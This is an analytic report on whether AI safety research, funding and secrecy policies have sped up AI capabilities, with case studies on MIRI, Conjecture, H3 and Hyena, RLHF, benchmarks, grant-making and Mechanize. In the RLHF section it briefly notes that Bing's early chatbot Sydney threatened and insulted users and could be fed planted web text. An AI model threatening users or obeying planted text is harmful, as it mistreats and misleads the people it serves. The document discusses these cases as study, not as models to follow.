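| 95% | 77% | 21% | 86% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 74% |

Conjecture concluded that its secrets would leak if it shared them with everyone in the company. Dividing people into small groups limits what each person can reveal. Suppose 30 people work in six groups of five, each group knows about only its own project, and each person has a 95% chance of not leaking. Any particular project then has a 77% chance of staying secret, compared with 21% if everyone knew about every project and anyone who leaked revealed them all. The chance that nobody leaks anything is 21% in both cases.

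The formula also leaves out time. Conjecture noted that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret in any given year, a group of five has a 77% chance of keeping it for one year but only a 28% chance of keeping it for five.

Independence means that one person leaking doesn't change the chance that a colleague will, which is unlikely to be true within a single company. Conjecture listed several things that make leaks more likely, including long projects, particularly frightening projects, and secrets that people have to keep from trusted friends. Some of these affect a whole team at once. If each person is 99% reliable half the time, when conditions are good, and 91% reliable the other half, when conditions are bad, the average is still 95%. But the chance that all 30 people keep the secrets is now about 40% instead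 of 21%, because leaks are concentrated in the bad periods, and a company that has one leak is more likely to have several.

Differences in reliability between people make a leak more likely. If 27 of the 30 never leak and the other three each have a 50% chance of leaking, average reliability is again 95%, but the chance of no leak falls to 12.5%. This company would gain far more from keeping those three people away from its secrets than from dividing everyone into small groups. But it would first have to identify them, and Conjecture doubted that people could predict how well they would keep a secret.

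Telling one more person a secret can make it safer if that person makes the others more reliable. Conjecture thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, so it considered adding a trusted person to some projects purely for emotional support. This person would know what a project was about but not its technical details. As an invented example, suppose that two isolated researchers are each 90% reliable, which gives them an 81% chance of keeping their secret. If a third person who is 95% reliable makes the other two equally reliable, the chance rises to 86%.

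Many leaks would never reach anyone who could use them. Conjecture wanted to keep hazardous information away from everybody, because each new person who hears it can pass it on. But a remark to a spouse who works in a hospital is much less likely to reach an AI developer than a post on a public forum. The table's last column assumes that one leak in ten reaches someone who could use it. With 30 people who are each 95% reliable, the chance of avoiding any leak is 21%, but the chance of avoiding a usable one is 86%. One in ten may be too low for a company whose employees have many friends in AI, and the share would rise as people repeated what they had heard. It would also vary with the secret, since working code is easier to use than a vague theory.

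### What outsiders can learn from the two cases

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's new secrecy policy, if only because it would give other researchers data on the consequences of closing research. So far, the data are mostly about how to run a closed group. MIRI kept most of its research private for at least two years while raising millions of dollars, and Conjecture's policy lets possible employees and partners read the company's secrecy rules without learning its secrets.

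Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm. If they never hear of a serious leak from either group, the researchers may have kept dangerous ideas secret or found none, or an idea may have leaked to someone who never revealed its source. To tell these apart, an independent reviewer would need a dated record of the ideas a group withheld and would have to check when other people published them. Secrecy achieved little if others published an idea three months later, but it probably delayed some progress in capabilities if the idea would clearly have helped developers and nobody else found it for five years.

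The same lack of information makes it hard to say how much secrecy slowed the research. MIRI's project failed, but so do many ambitious projects that publish everything, and outsiders can't examine the work to see whether a reader would have spotted the problem. The failure also makes MIRI a fairly easy test of whether people can keep secrets, because hardly anyone has a reason to steal a method that doesn't work or take it to a better-paid job at an AI company. Members of a safety group that found a much cheaper way to train powerful systems would face far more temptation.

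## Has published safety research made AI more capable?

Some published safety research has made AI more capable, or at least more useful. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed and the company later used in ChatGPT. Interpretability research has influenced the design of some new kinds of network, though it deserves only part of the credit. Researchers with safety funding have also written benchmarks that gave developers targets and, in at least one case, problems to train on. It is hard to say how soon someone else would have done the same in any of these cases.

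### Induction heads and cheaper networks

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Lena Novak" and later says "Lena" again, the head finds the token that followed the first "Lena" and makes the model more likely to predict "Novak" next.

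In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), researchers at Anthropic connected induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has just read. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They thought in-context learning mattered for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate.

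Other researchers used this work to look for a replacement for attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models need less computation because they keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token. But they were worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

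The paper tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, which came from the induction-heads research, a special symbol appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must recall the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" and must answer "2". A model with attention got 100% on both tasks. The better of two existing state space models got 36% on the first and 86% on the second.

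Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part holds the most recent tokens, another can hold a value for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them let the layer compare an earlier token with the current one. H3 scored at least 99.8% on both tasks.

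They then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. An ordinary transformer scored 20.6.

| Type of layer | No attention | Two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

In models without attention, H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. But the most successful model was the hybrid with two attention layers, where H3 made little difference. With the same two layers, the older design already beat the transformer by 0.8 points, and H3 increased the lead to 1.0. Fu and colleagues also reported that a larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone studied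 induction heads.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, removed attention altogether. They extended the set of artificial tasks, again drawing on interpretability research, and used it to choose between designs. A model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer of the same size with about a fifth less computation, but their smallest model saved almost none. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. All their language models had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

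In a post about the research, Poli and colleagues wrote that it "would not have been possible without" several lines of earlier work, including studies of the mechanisms inside transformers. Researchers tend to be generous in acknowledgements, so this is weak evidence on its own. The tests are better evidence. Each took a few minutes, and designs that did well on them also tended to do well on real text, so the team could reject a bad idea without training a full language model. Interpretability research helped them decide what to test, but the idea of testing networks on small recall problems was older, and Fu and colleagues took their second task from a 2016 paper, which predates the transformer.

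### What became of these designs

StripedHyena, Hyena's 7-billion-parameter successor, reintroduced attention alongside Hyena-style layers. Its developers report in *Architectures for longer sequences and efficient inference* that it trained over 20% faster than an optimised transformer on texts of 64,000 tokens. This gain is much smaller than the 100-fold speed-up at the same length, which was for a single layer with no attention. A whole model spends much of its time on other operations, and StripedHyena still had some attention layers.

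Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, had more influence. One of Mamba's two creators was Tri Dao, who had worked on H3. Mamba matched good transformers for the same training computation and needed less computation to generate text. One interpretability researcher had argued that advances like H3 were extremely unlikely to improve the best models. After Mamba, he thought that argument was substantially weaker, but he still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

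By 2025, hybrids of this kind were in commercial use. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 combined layers from Mamba's second version with a few attention layers, and Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, used a later version of StripedHyena. None of these was the strongest general-purpose model of its time. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading systems of 2026 use anything derived from H3.

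Developers also found other ways to handle long texts. In *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (June 2023), Poli and colleagues noted that Anthropic already offered a model that could take in 100,000 tokens and that another company had got a transformer to 65,000. One reason for these longer limits was FlashAttention, a faster way of computing ordinary attention, developed by the same Stanford laboratory as H3. The laboratory, Hazy Research (2023), had heard that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were using it. FlashAttention changes how a chip reads and writes memory and does not draw on work on induction heads, so the laboratory's biggest contribution to handling long texts at that point probably came from engineering.

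### The dispute over interpretability's record

H3 alarmed some safety researchers and was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote their advice on publishing interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and Hyena, cited the papers as proof that understanding networks can help people build them, but said these two were unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer. One commenter said that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as he knew, none had lasted as models grew. He still thought a rare exception could matter a lot.

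Another reader granted that interpretability had rarely led to lasting gains in capability, but thought it had led to just as few gains in alignment, and that many more papers used it for capabilities. He wanted researchers to study models' values instead of their workings in general, because findings about values would be harder to use for anything else. Others replied that general understanding takes longer to become useful, and that it could reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

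Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher, makes the much stronger claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field has already led to many improvements. His examples include H3 and a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a better classifier. He also says that sustained study of attention led to "numerous fundamental improvements". For example, researchers found that transformers attend heavily to certain tokens, often the first few, even when these carry little meaning. They could then keep those tokens when a model processes a very long text. Potts also credits careful study of how transformers represent word order with helping to make today's very long prompts possible.

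In an earlier online debate, one participant thought the record of transparency research showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". He asked for one substantial advance at the frontier that this research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested the Hyena architecture, if it turned out to work as well as described in its paper.

Both sides could be right, because they counted different things. Potts counted any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis by people trying to improve them, while his opponent counted only decisive contributions to the best models. Many of Potts's examples would have happened without a safety field, since developers need to study their own networks. Potts was defending his field against sceptics, which gave him a reason to count generously, but he conceded that it had not come close to making AI safer. This concession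 matters when deciding whether to restrict interpretability, because if its safety benefits are still small, even a modest contribution to capabilities could outweigh them.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano describes the origins of RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expected the simplest workable plans for alignment would have people judge an AI's actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it towards the actions they preferred. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. Christiano wanted to show that they were affordable, so that researchers would move on to harder problems, such as how to judge work that people can't assess without help.

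Paul Christiano's first project at OpenAI, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), succeeded in 2017. A colleague's team had RLHF working with language models by 2019, and Christiano thought a later paper made the method look ready for products. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

Christiano thought RLHF made AI more useful, which could speed up development indirectly by bringing in money, but he did not think it increased the abilities that make AI dangerous. His main critic in the comments, who had compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment, agreed that money was the issue. The two then tried to convert that figure into time, and their exchange contains some of the few numerical estimates of how much a safety technique has sped up AI.

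Christiano first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. The critic explained that he was comparing it with all AI investment in 2023, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion, so it was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated the full effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

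These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two disagreed more about RLHF's share. The critic credited RLHF with at least half the effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, so his estimate for RLHF must be close to zero. He thought people were responding to a free chatbot that anyone could use, after years of progress that most of them had not noticed. In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

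Two comparisons could help settle the matter. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained by imitation and one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. The critic cited Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for threatening and insulting its users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, and called the result economically unviable. A third commenter pointed out that ordinary tests may miss the difference between the methods, since companies worry most about what their products will do when people try to provoke them.

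Sydney is some evidence, but the claim about how Microsoft trained it was a guess by someone outside the company. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. A large company may well have needed RLHF to release a chatbot under its own name, even if RLHF added little to what the underlying model could do.

The two also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. The critic noted that long after OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT's predecessors were based on, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had a system for RLHF. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have done the same or something equally good. The critic excluded Schulman too, because Schulman was also partly motivated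 by safety, so his example didn't show what people outside the safety field would have done.

Restricting publication would probably have made little difference to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had developed RLHF itself. Other companies could read about RLHF from 2017, but if the critic is right, almost none of them built it into a product until ChatGPT drew attention to its value five years later. A safety group that wanted to avoid a repeat would have to consider where its members work and what their employers will release, as well as what they publish.

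Christiano thought that if safety-minded people had done harm, it was mainly by helping to train large language models in the first place. That was deliberate capabilities work rather than a side effect of safety research, though it may be a reason to worry about the careers of people safety funders support.

### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark can advance capabilities even if it contains no discovery, because it shows developers where their models are weak and whether a change has helped. If a computer can check the answers, developers can also train on similar problems, or on the problems themselves.

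MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, is a documented case. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. At the time, Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also supported MIRI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data, used them to train a model that checks each step of a solution, and kept the other 500 for testing. They also had a safety motive, hoping that rewarding sound reasoning would produce models whose reasoning people could follow. But OpenAI had already published 8,500 school-level problems of its own in 2021 and could have paid people to write more, so MATH probably saved it some money and a few months at most.

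Critics of Open Philanthropy have made a similar complaint about FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. They say that a benchmark of tasks that people do better than AI encourages companies to close the gap. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the original problems. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but the agreement was only verbal.

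The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, and QbitAI reported that one solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026. This rise doesn't show that FrontierMath caused the progress, because AI companies were working hard on mathematics anyway and scores would rise just as fast if the benchmark only measured progress. To test whether it contributed, someone would have to compare models' progress on public problems with their progress on equally hard problems that no developer had known about.

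Benchmarks can also mislead donors about what they are paying for. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues, tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable. The researchers gave each of dozens of language models a single capabilities score, which combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capabilities scores across models.

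Researchers found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, so a company could raise its "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. Scores on other benchmarks, including some tests of bias and calibration, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. The researchers advised the field to focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models grow.

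The models in this study are now old, and a benchmark's correlation with capability can change as developers train their models differently. The study also doesn't show that safety research had made any of the models more capable, but it shows that a grant for improving certain safety scores may in effect pay for capabilities research, because making a model more capable is the easiest way to improve those scores. A donor could avoid this by choosing different benchmarks, without excluding anyone.

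### How soon would someone else have found it?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is a rough indication of how long an AI developer can keep an advantage.

Suppose that dangerous systems are three years away, that a leaked finding does its harm evenly over that time, and that the leaker is responsible only for harm done before someone else would have made the same discovery. If that would have taken four months, the counterfactual share is 4 ÷ 36, or about 0.11. If it would have taken two years, the share is about 0.67. In the admission model used earlier, with a 10% chance of diversion and a harm 20 times the person's benefit, the expected harm is 0.22 times the benefit in the first case and 1.33 times in the second, so a group should admit the person in the first case and refuse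 in the second.

The four-month figure could easily be wrong for a single finding. Epoch compared whole models, and a developer can match a rival's results without knowing how the rival got them. Open developers can also read published research and train on the outputs of closed models, so they may catch up much faster than they could discover a method that nobody had published or used in a product. But they usually have less computing power, so they may know about a method for months before they can use it at full scale. In that case, knowledge spreads faster than the gap between the models suggests.

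An average also hides large differences between findings. The older state space hybrid had most of H3's advantage before H3 existed, and other developers were already extending transformers to long texts. A counterfactual share of 0.1 or 0.2 for induction heads therefore seems reasonable, though this is only a judgement. RLHF's share is much less certain. Rivals left it unused for years after OpenAI published it, which suggests they might have taken a long time to invent it themselves. But they may have ignored it only because their models were too weak to be worth refining, and once that changed they would have had a strong reason to look for such a method.

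### What a proper study would measure

RLHF and H3 are cases that people noticed, so they can't show how often safety research advances capabilities. A proper study would take a random sample of safety papers and a matched sample of other machine-learning papers from the same years, then trace which ones influenced later models. Citations would be a start, but some are only courtesies, and they miss any work that companies use without saying so. The researchers would therefore also need to interview engineers confidentially.

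They would then have to measure the size of each effect, perhaps by removing components from models, as Gundlach and colleagues did. For H3, this would mean comparing the best design researchers had before the induction-heads paper with the best one they found after it, at several sizes and with the same amount of tuning. RLHF mainly affected usefulness, so it would need a different test, such as comparing how many people keep using chatbots trained with and without it.

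The hardest part is estimating when others would have made the same discovery. Researchers could look for cases where two teams independently found the same thing, and record how much time passed between the two discoveries. A dated record of what a company or safety group had withheld would be even more useful. The study should also record how much each paper helped safety, since a paper that brings AGI a day closer may still be worth publishing.

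No one appears to have published a study like this. Much of the evidence it would need is in the internal records of AI companies, including what their engineers read and tried, and of closed groups such as MIRI and Conjecture.

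## How do funders and training programmes decide whom to admit?

Funders and training programmes seem to choose people mainly for their ability and for who can vouch for them. Some grant-makers also worry that an applicant will end up making AI more capable, but they rarely say when this was the deciding reason. Two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects, have publicly explained their thinking about it. The worry became much more concrete in April 2025, when three people from Epoch AI, a research group funded largely by safety-minded donors, founded a company to automate work.

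### What fund managers have said

In 2023 a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have donated a six-figure sum, but suspected that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities research. Two of the fund's managers replied with their personal views.

One of the fund's managers, who mostly assessed projects outside alignment, could not promise that a donation would do more good than harm. The manager doubted anyone could be more than 60% or 70% confident that an action meant to improve the long-term future would do so, and thought the most obvious way for a grant to backfire was by advancing capabilities more than safety. On average, the fund's managers were more hopeful than many of their critics about aligning systems similar to today's. Research on aligning such systems probably does more to advance capabilities as a side effect than other safety research does.

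A funder can respond to this uncertainty by making many grants that are each slightly more likely to help than to harm. For example, if a fund makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the expected total is 20 units of good, and the chance that the total is positive is about 97%. The manager saw two problems with this approach. Grants that rest on the same view of AI tend to fail together, and if all 100 succeed or fail as one, the chance of doing good is only 60%. A single very bad grant can also outweigh the rest. If one of the 100 does 30 units of harm, the expected total becomes about 10 units of harm. Screening applicants helps with the second problem only if the fund can recognise the very bad grant in advance.

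The other manager worked at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and had recently assessed more of the fund's AI safety applications than any colleague. If the fund had more money, this manager wanted it to make more grants to promising people to learn skills. The manager expected these grants to be good value, but more likely to advance AI capabilities as a side effect than grants to people who could already get a job at a company such as Anthropic and choose not to. That seems right, because turning down a well-paid job at an AI company is some evidence of a person's priorities, and beginners haven't had that choice. Beginners also spend much of their time learning to train and debug neural networks, skills that capabilities teams need too.

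Refusing an applicant can also advance capabilities. The manager from ARC Evals guessed that the fund's lack of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic, because there were so few other safety jobs. Some people were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams just to get a reasonably secure job close to safety work. The earlier admission model includes the chance that a person diverts the work to capabilities, but a funder should compare that chance with what the person would do without the grant. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of taking a capabilities job if the fund supports them and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The grant reduces expected capabilities work unless the training would make the applicant more than three times as productive in such a job.

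Like Christiano, the same manager thought that safety-minded people had advanced capabilities mostly by working on them directly, with applied work on RLHF as the one exception. The manager guessed that research is about ten times as effective at achieving its aim as at producing a side effect. On that guess, someone who spends ten years on safety research advances capabilities about as much as they would in one year on a capabilities team. A funder who accepts this has more reason to worry that grantees will move to capabilities jobs than that their papers will advance capabilities.

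Those jobs are hard to predict from people's opinions. The manager who mostly assessed other projects pointed out that the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, were worried about safety before they started the company, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to their first funder. A funder selecting for concern about AI risk would probably have approved of them. People who take the danger seriously may decide to build the technology themselves before someone less careful does.

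This manager also checked colleagues' grants for possible harms, but thought that perhaps none of the resulting warnings had been about capabilities. They were more often about an applicant's professional integrity or treatment of other people. Private information helps with those questions because a former colleague may know something the application leaves out. It helps less with judging whether the research would advance AI capabilities as a side effect, which a technically skilled reader can often tell from the proposal itself.

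### Selection by reputation and acquaintance

The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, admits only people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that people can earn this trust by posting a lot of excellent alignment research on LessWrong, a larger and less selective site. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

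Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, so this rule does not keep information from capabilities researchers. It may favour less discreet people, because a researcher who has kept hazardous ideas private has less to show. The rule makes more sense as a way to maintain the quality of discussion.

Training programmes reject most of their applicants. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes the programme's admission rate as nearly as competitive as Harvard's, which is roughly 4%. If MATS admits 5%, it has to turn away 95 of every 100 applicants, even if it trusts them all. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the programme considered someone a risk.

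Strangers are also at a disadvantage because it takes time to assess them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet anyone who applied from the internet. If vetting takes two hours per person, 200 applications from strangers would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. A small team may reasonably decide to recruit people it already knows instead. Doing so excludes the same people as a policy of admitting only trusted researchers, although nobody has judged them to be dangerous. Transformer attributes the field's closedness to speed and familiarity rather than to fear of leaks.

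A few donors pay for much of AI safety research and training. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. MATS and ARENA, another training programme, depend on a small circle of donors with similar views. In 2023 the manager from ARC Evals said that the Long-Term Future Fund was basically the only funder of independent alignment research. With so few funders, one of them can stop a harmful project because the applicant has nowhere else to go, but no other funder can correct the mistake if it misjudges an applicant.

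### Jobs at AI companies

Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees later took jobs at companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. The fund had not kept good records of the harm its grants might have done. A fund manager could not have listed the ten worst grants, but said the fund was working on it.

A programme could easily count how many of its alumni work at AI companies, but it would learn little from that number alone about whether they had misused their training. Many of these employees work on safety. The induction-heads research, for example, came from Anthropic. Company staff can also often study the most capable models more closely than outsiders can. People also leave AI companies for nonprofits and government. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came from a leading AI company, as did several of its researchers. Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI in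 2019, and a check on him that year would have missed what he did after leaving. He founded the organisation where METR began and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

However, people on safety teams can still do work that advances capabilities, as happened with RLHF. A company can also use its safety research to make its other work look more responsible than it is. The fund manager who mostly assessed other projects thought safety work at the large companies was a good or even great idea, but not by a wide margin, and accepted that reasonable people disagreed.

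This manager was much more critical of people who take other jobs at these companies to gain experience for later safety work. They could learn nearly as much from working on advertising at Google or collision detection at Tesla, without helping to build the most capable systems. The manager also worried that people who work at an AI company gradually adopt its views.

A useful survey would therefore ask alumni what their jobs involve, and repeat the question every few years because people change teams. It would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who were narrowly rejected. Having 10% of alumni work on capabilities would be a good result for a programme if 20% of that group did the same.

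### The founding of Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. One forum commenter put its total funding from Open Philanthropy at $9 million.

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (17 April 2025) said they had started a company to make simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent would attempt office work in the simulation and improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The founders wanted to automate all work "as soon as possible". They estimated the potential market from total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

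All three founders had worked at Epoch. Matthew Barnett had already left, while Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay for about another month (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, publicly called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the launch as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most capable models.

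The most serious accusation was that the founders had taken money meant for safety and used the results to speed up AI. Barnett denied this. He said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had paid his salary contained nothing about slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that an employee should have to follow a former donor's wishes forever.

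A critic replied that "meaningful" left room for some use, though he did not claim that Barnett had chosen the word to mislead. Another thought Barnett must have used what he had learned about AI trends when he decided such a company could make money. Neither produced evidence that Mechanize had used Epoch's unpublished work.

Epoch also publishes much of its research, which Mechanize was as free to use as anyone else. But Mechanize's founders had also gained experience, contacts and a reputation from Epoch, which a stranger could not have copied and a funder can hardly take back.

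### Whether the founders broke a promise

Defenders of the founders argued that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. It tried to find out what was happening in AI, and people with very different opinions used its results. Jaime Sevilla, its director, said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. By 2025 he supported faster AI development, though he stayed at Epoch and said his colleagues held a range of views.

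The founders of Mechanize had also discussed their opinions openly and at length on podcasts. One listener was confident after hearing them that they rejected the usual arguments about AI risk and did not see themselves as part of the safety community. If they believed that automation would make people much richer and that the danger was small, starting the company was consistent with what they had said.

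Some donors may still have misunderstood what they were paying for. In early 2023 Epoch asked for money on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk, to cover its work until September 2025. It was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One commenter suggested that Epoch's description of itself might have been accurate when donors gave but outdated by the time Epoch spent the money. If the change was large enough, Epoch might have had a duty to return what was left or pass it to another group. The commenter did not claim that this had happened, and noted that donors had received the research they paid for.

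Another objection is that if sceptics leave a group that forecasts AI progress to profit from speeding AI up, colleagues and funders will be less willing to trust the next sceptic. One critic called this a massive burning of the commons, and expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money as a result. Forecasting groups depend on this trust because they need some members who doubt the danger, and they need all their members to share what they know with one another. This objection is more convincing than those about money or a broken promise, because it holds even if everything Barnett said was true. But it also makes honest sceptics responsible for protecting a community they may never have claimed to belong to.

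A more moderate critic compared the case to rules that stop government officials from taking certain jobs soon after they leave office. These rules exist partly because the public may suspect corruption even where there is none. He imagined a lawyer who gains skills and a reputation at an environmental group and then goes straight to a well-paid job at a timber company. Most people would think badly of this lawyer, even if no contract forbade the move. The critic thought people have some duty to avoid such moves for a limited time, but he would probably have said Barnett had not broken it.

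### What Mechanize has done since

The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reported that Mechanize began with software development. According to the company's job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, its engineers make training environments to sell to the leading AI laboratories. So its customers are the developers that advocates of restriction most want to keep safety research away from.

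In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. The next month it released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write software that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth about $1.5 billion. Google would license the company's technology non-exclusively and hire some of its staff (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). Mechanize then had about 35 people (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026).

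By 12 September Google had completed a deal to hire part of the team, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese report based on Business Insider. Besiroglu's online profile showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly joined him. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear.

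Google's interest in Mechanize greatly weakens an argument one forum commenter made when it launched, that it was strange to be so worried because start-ups with wild ambitions are common and usually fail. But the reported $1.5 billion shows what the team might be worth to Google, not how much it speeds up AI as a whole. Google's coding agents were widely considered worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Mechanize may mainly help Google catch up. That could still advance the frontier indirectly if stronger competition makes the other companies move faster.

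Epoch's donors are responsible for only part of whatever Mechanize achieved, and nobody has shown how large that part is. Other companies might have made similar training environments, and researchers this skilled could probably have found jobs at an AI company without ever working at Epoch. Sevilla said he had had such opportunities himself.

### Could screening have prevented it?

A rule against admitting strangers would not have stopped Mechanize. Its founders were well known in the field and had years of published work, so they would have passed the usual tests of acquaintance and track record. One of them, Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch and would have been among the people applying the rule.

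A test of opinions might have excluded the three, since their scepticism was public by 2025. It would have worked less well when Epoch began if its members changed their minds later, as Sevilla did. It could also have made Epoch's research worse. One of the three thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away, and a forecasting group that rejects such people will tend to produce the forecasts its recruiters already believed. Critics answered that some people expect AGI to take decades and still consider it very dangerous, so a group could hire them and keep a range of views about timing. Such a group would still have few members who doubted the danger itself.

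Some critics preferred to select for behaviour. A group would hire people with any opinion about AI risk if they accepted certain limits on what they did afterwards, such as not starting a company that speeds up AI. Journalists with different politics can similarly agree not to take bribes from the people they write about. But sceptics about AI risk have little reason to accept the limit on starting companies, because they see speeding up AI as harmless or even good. Those who accept it will mostly be people who already fear AI, so the group will still lose its range of opinion.

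Such limits are also hard to enforce. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. An informal norm relies on disapproval from others in the field, which matters less to someone who no longer wants their respect. Elmore and others expressed strong disapproval of Mechanize, but its founders carried on.

A funder could also look for people who have kept difficult promises, whatever they think about AI. One critic of Mechanize said he would be willing to give opportunities to someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if they held opposite views to his. Another suggested that a strong attraction to money might predict trouble better than any opinion. These qualities are hard to assess in an interview, so a funder would probably have to rely on people who had worked with the applicant, which would again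 put strangers at a disadvantage.

### Refusals and conditions

No AI safety funder appears to publish a list of applicants it refused because they might advance capabilities. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists only the grants it makes. One of its managers mentioned a few promising grants that the fund could not make, but the obstacles were legal problems or bad publicity. In the most promising of these cases, a manager tried to put the applicant in touch with another funder, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought the project was dangerous.

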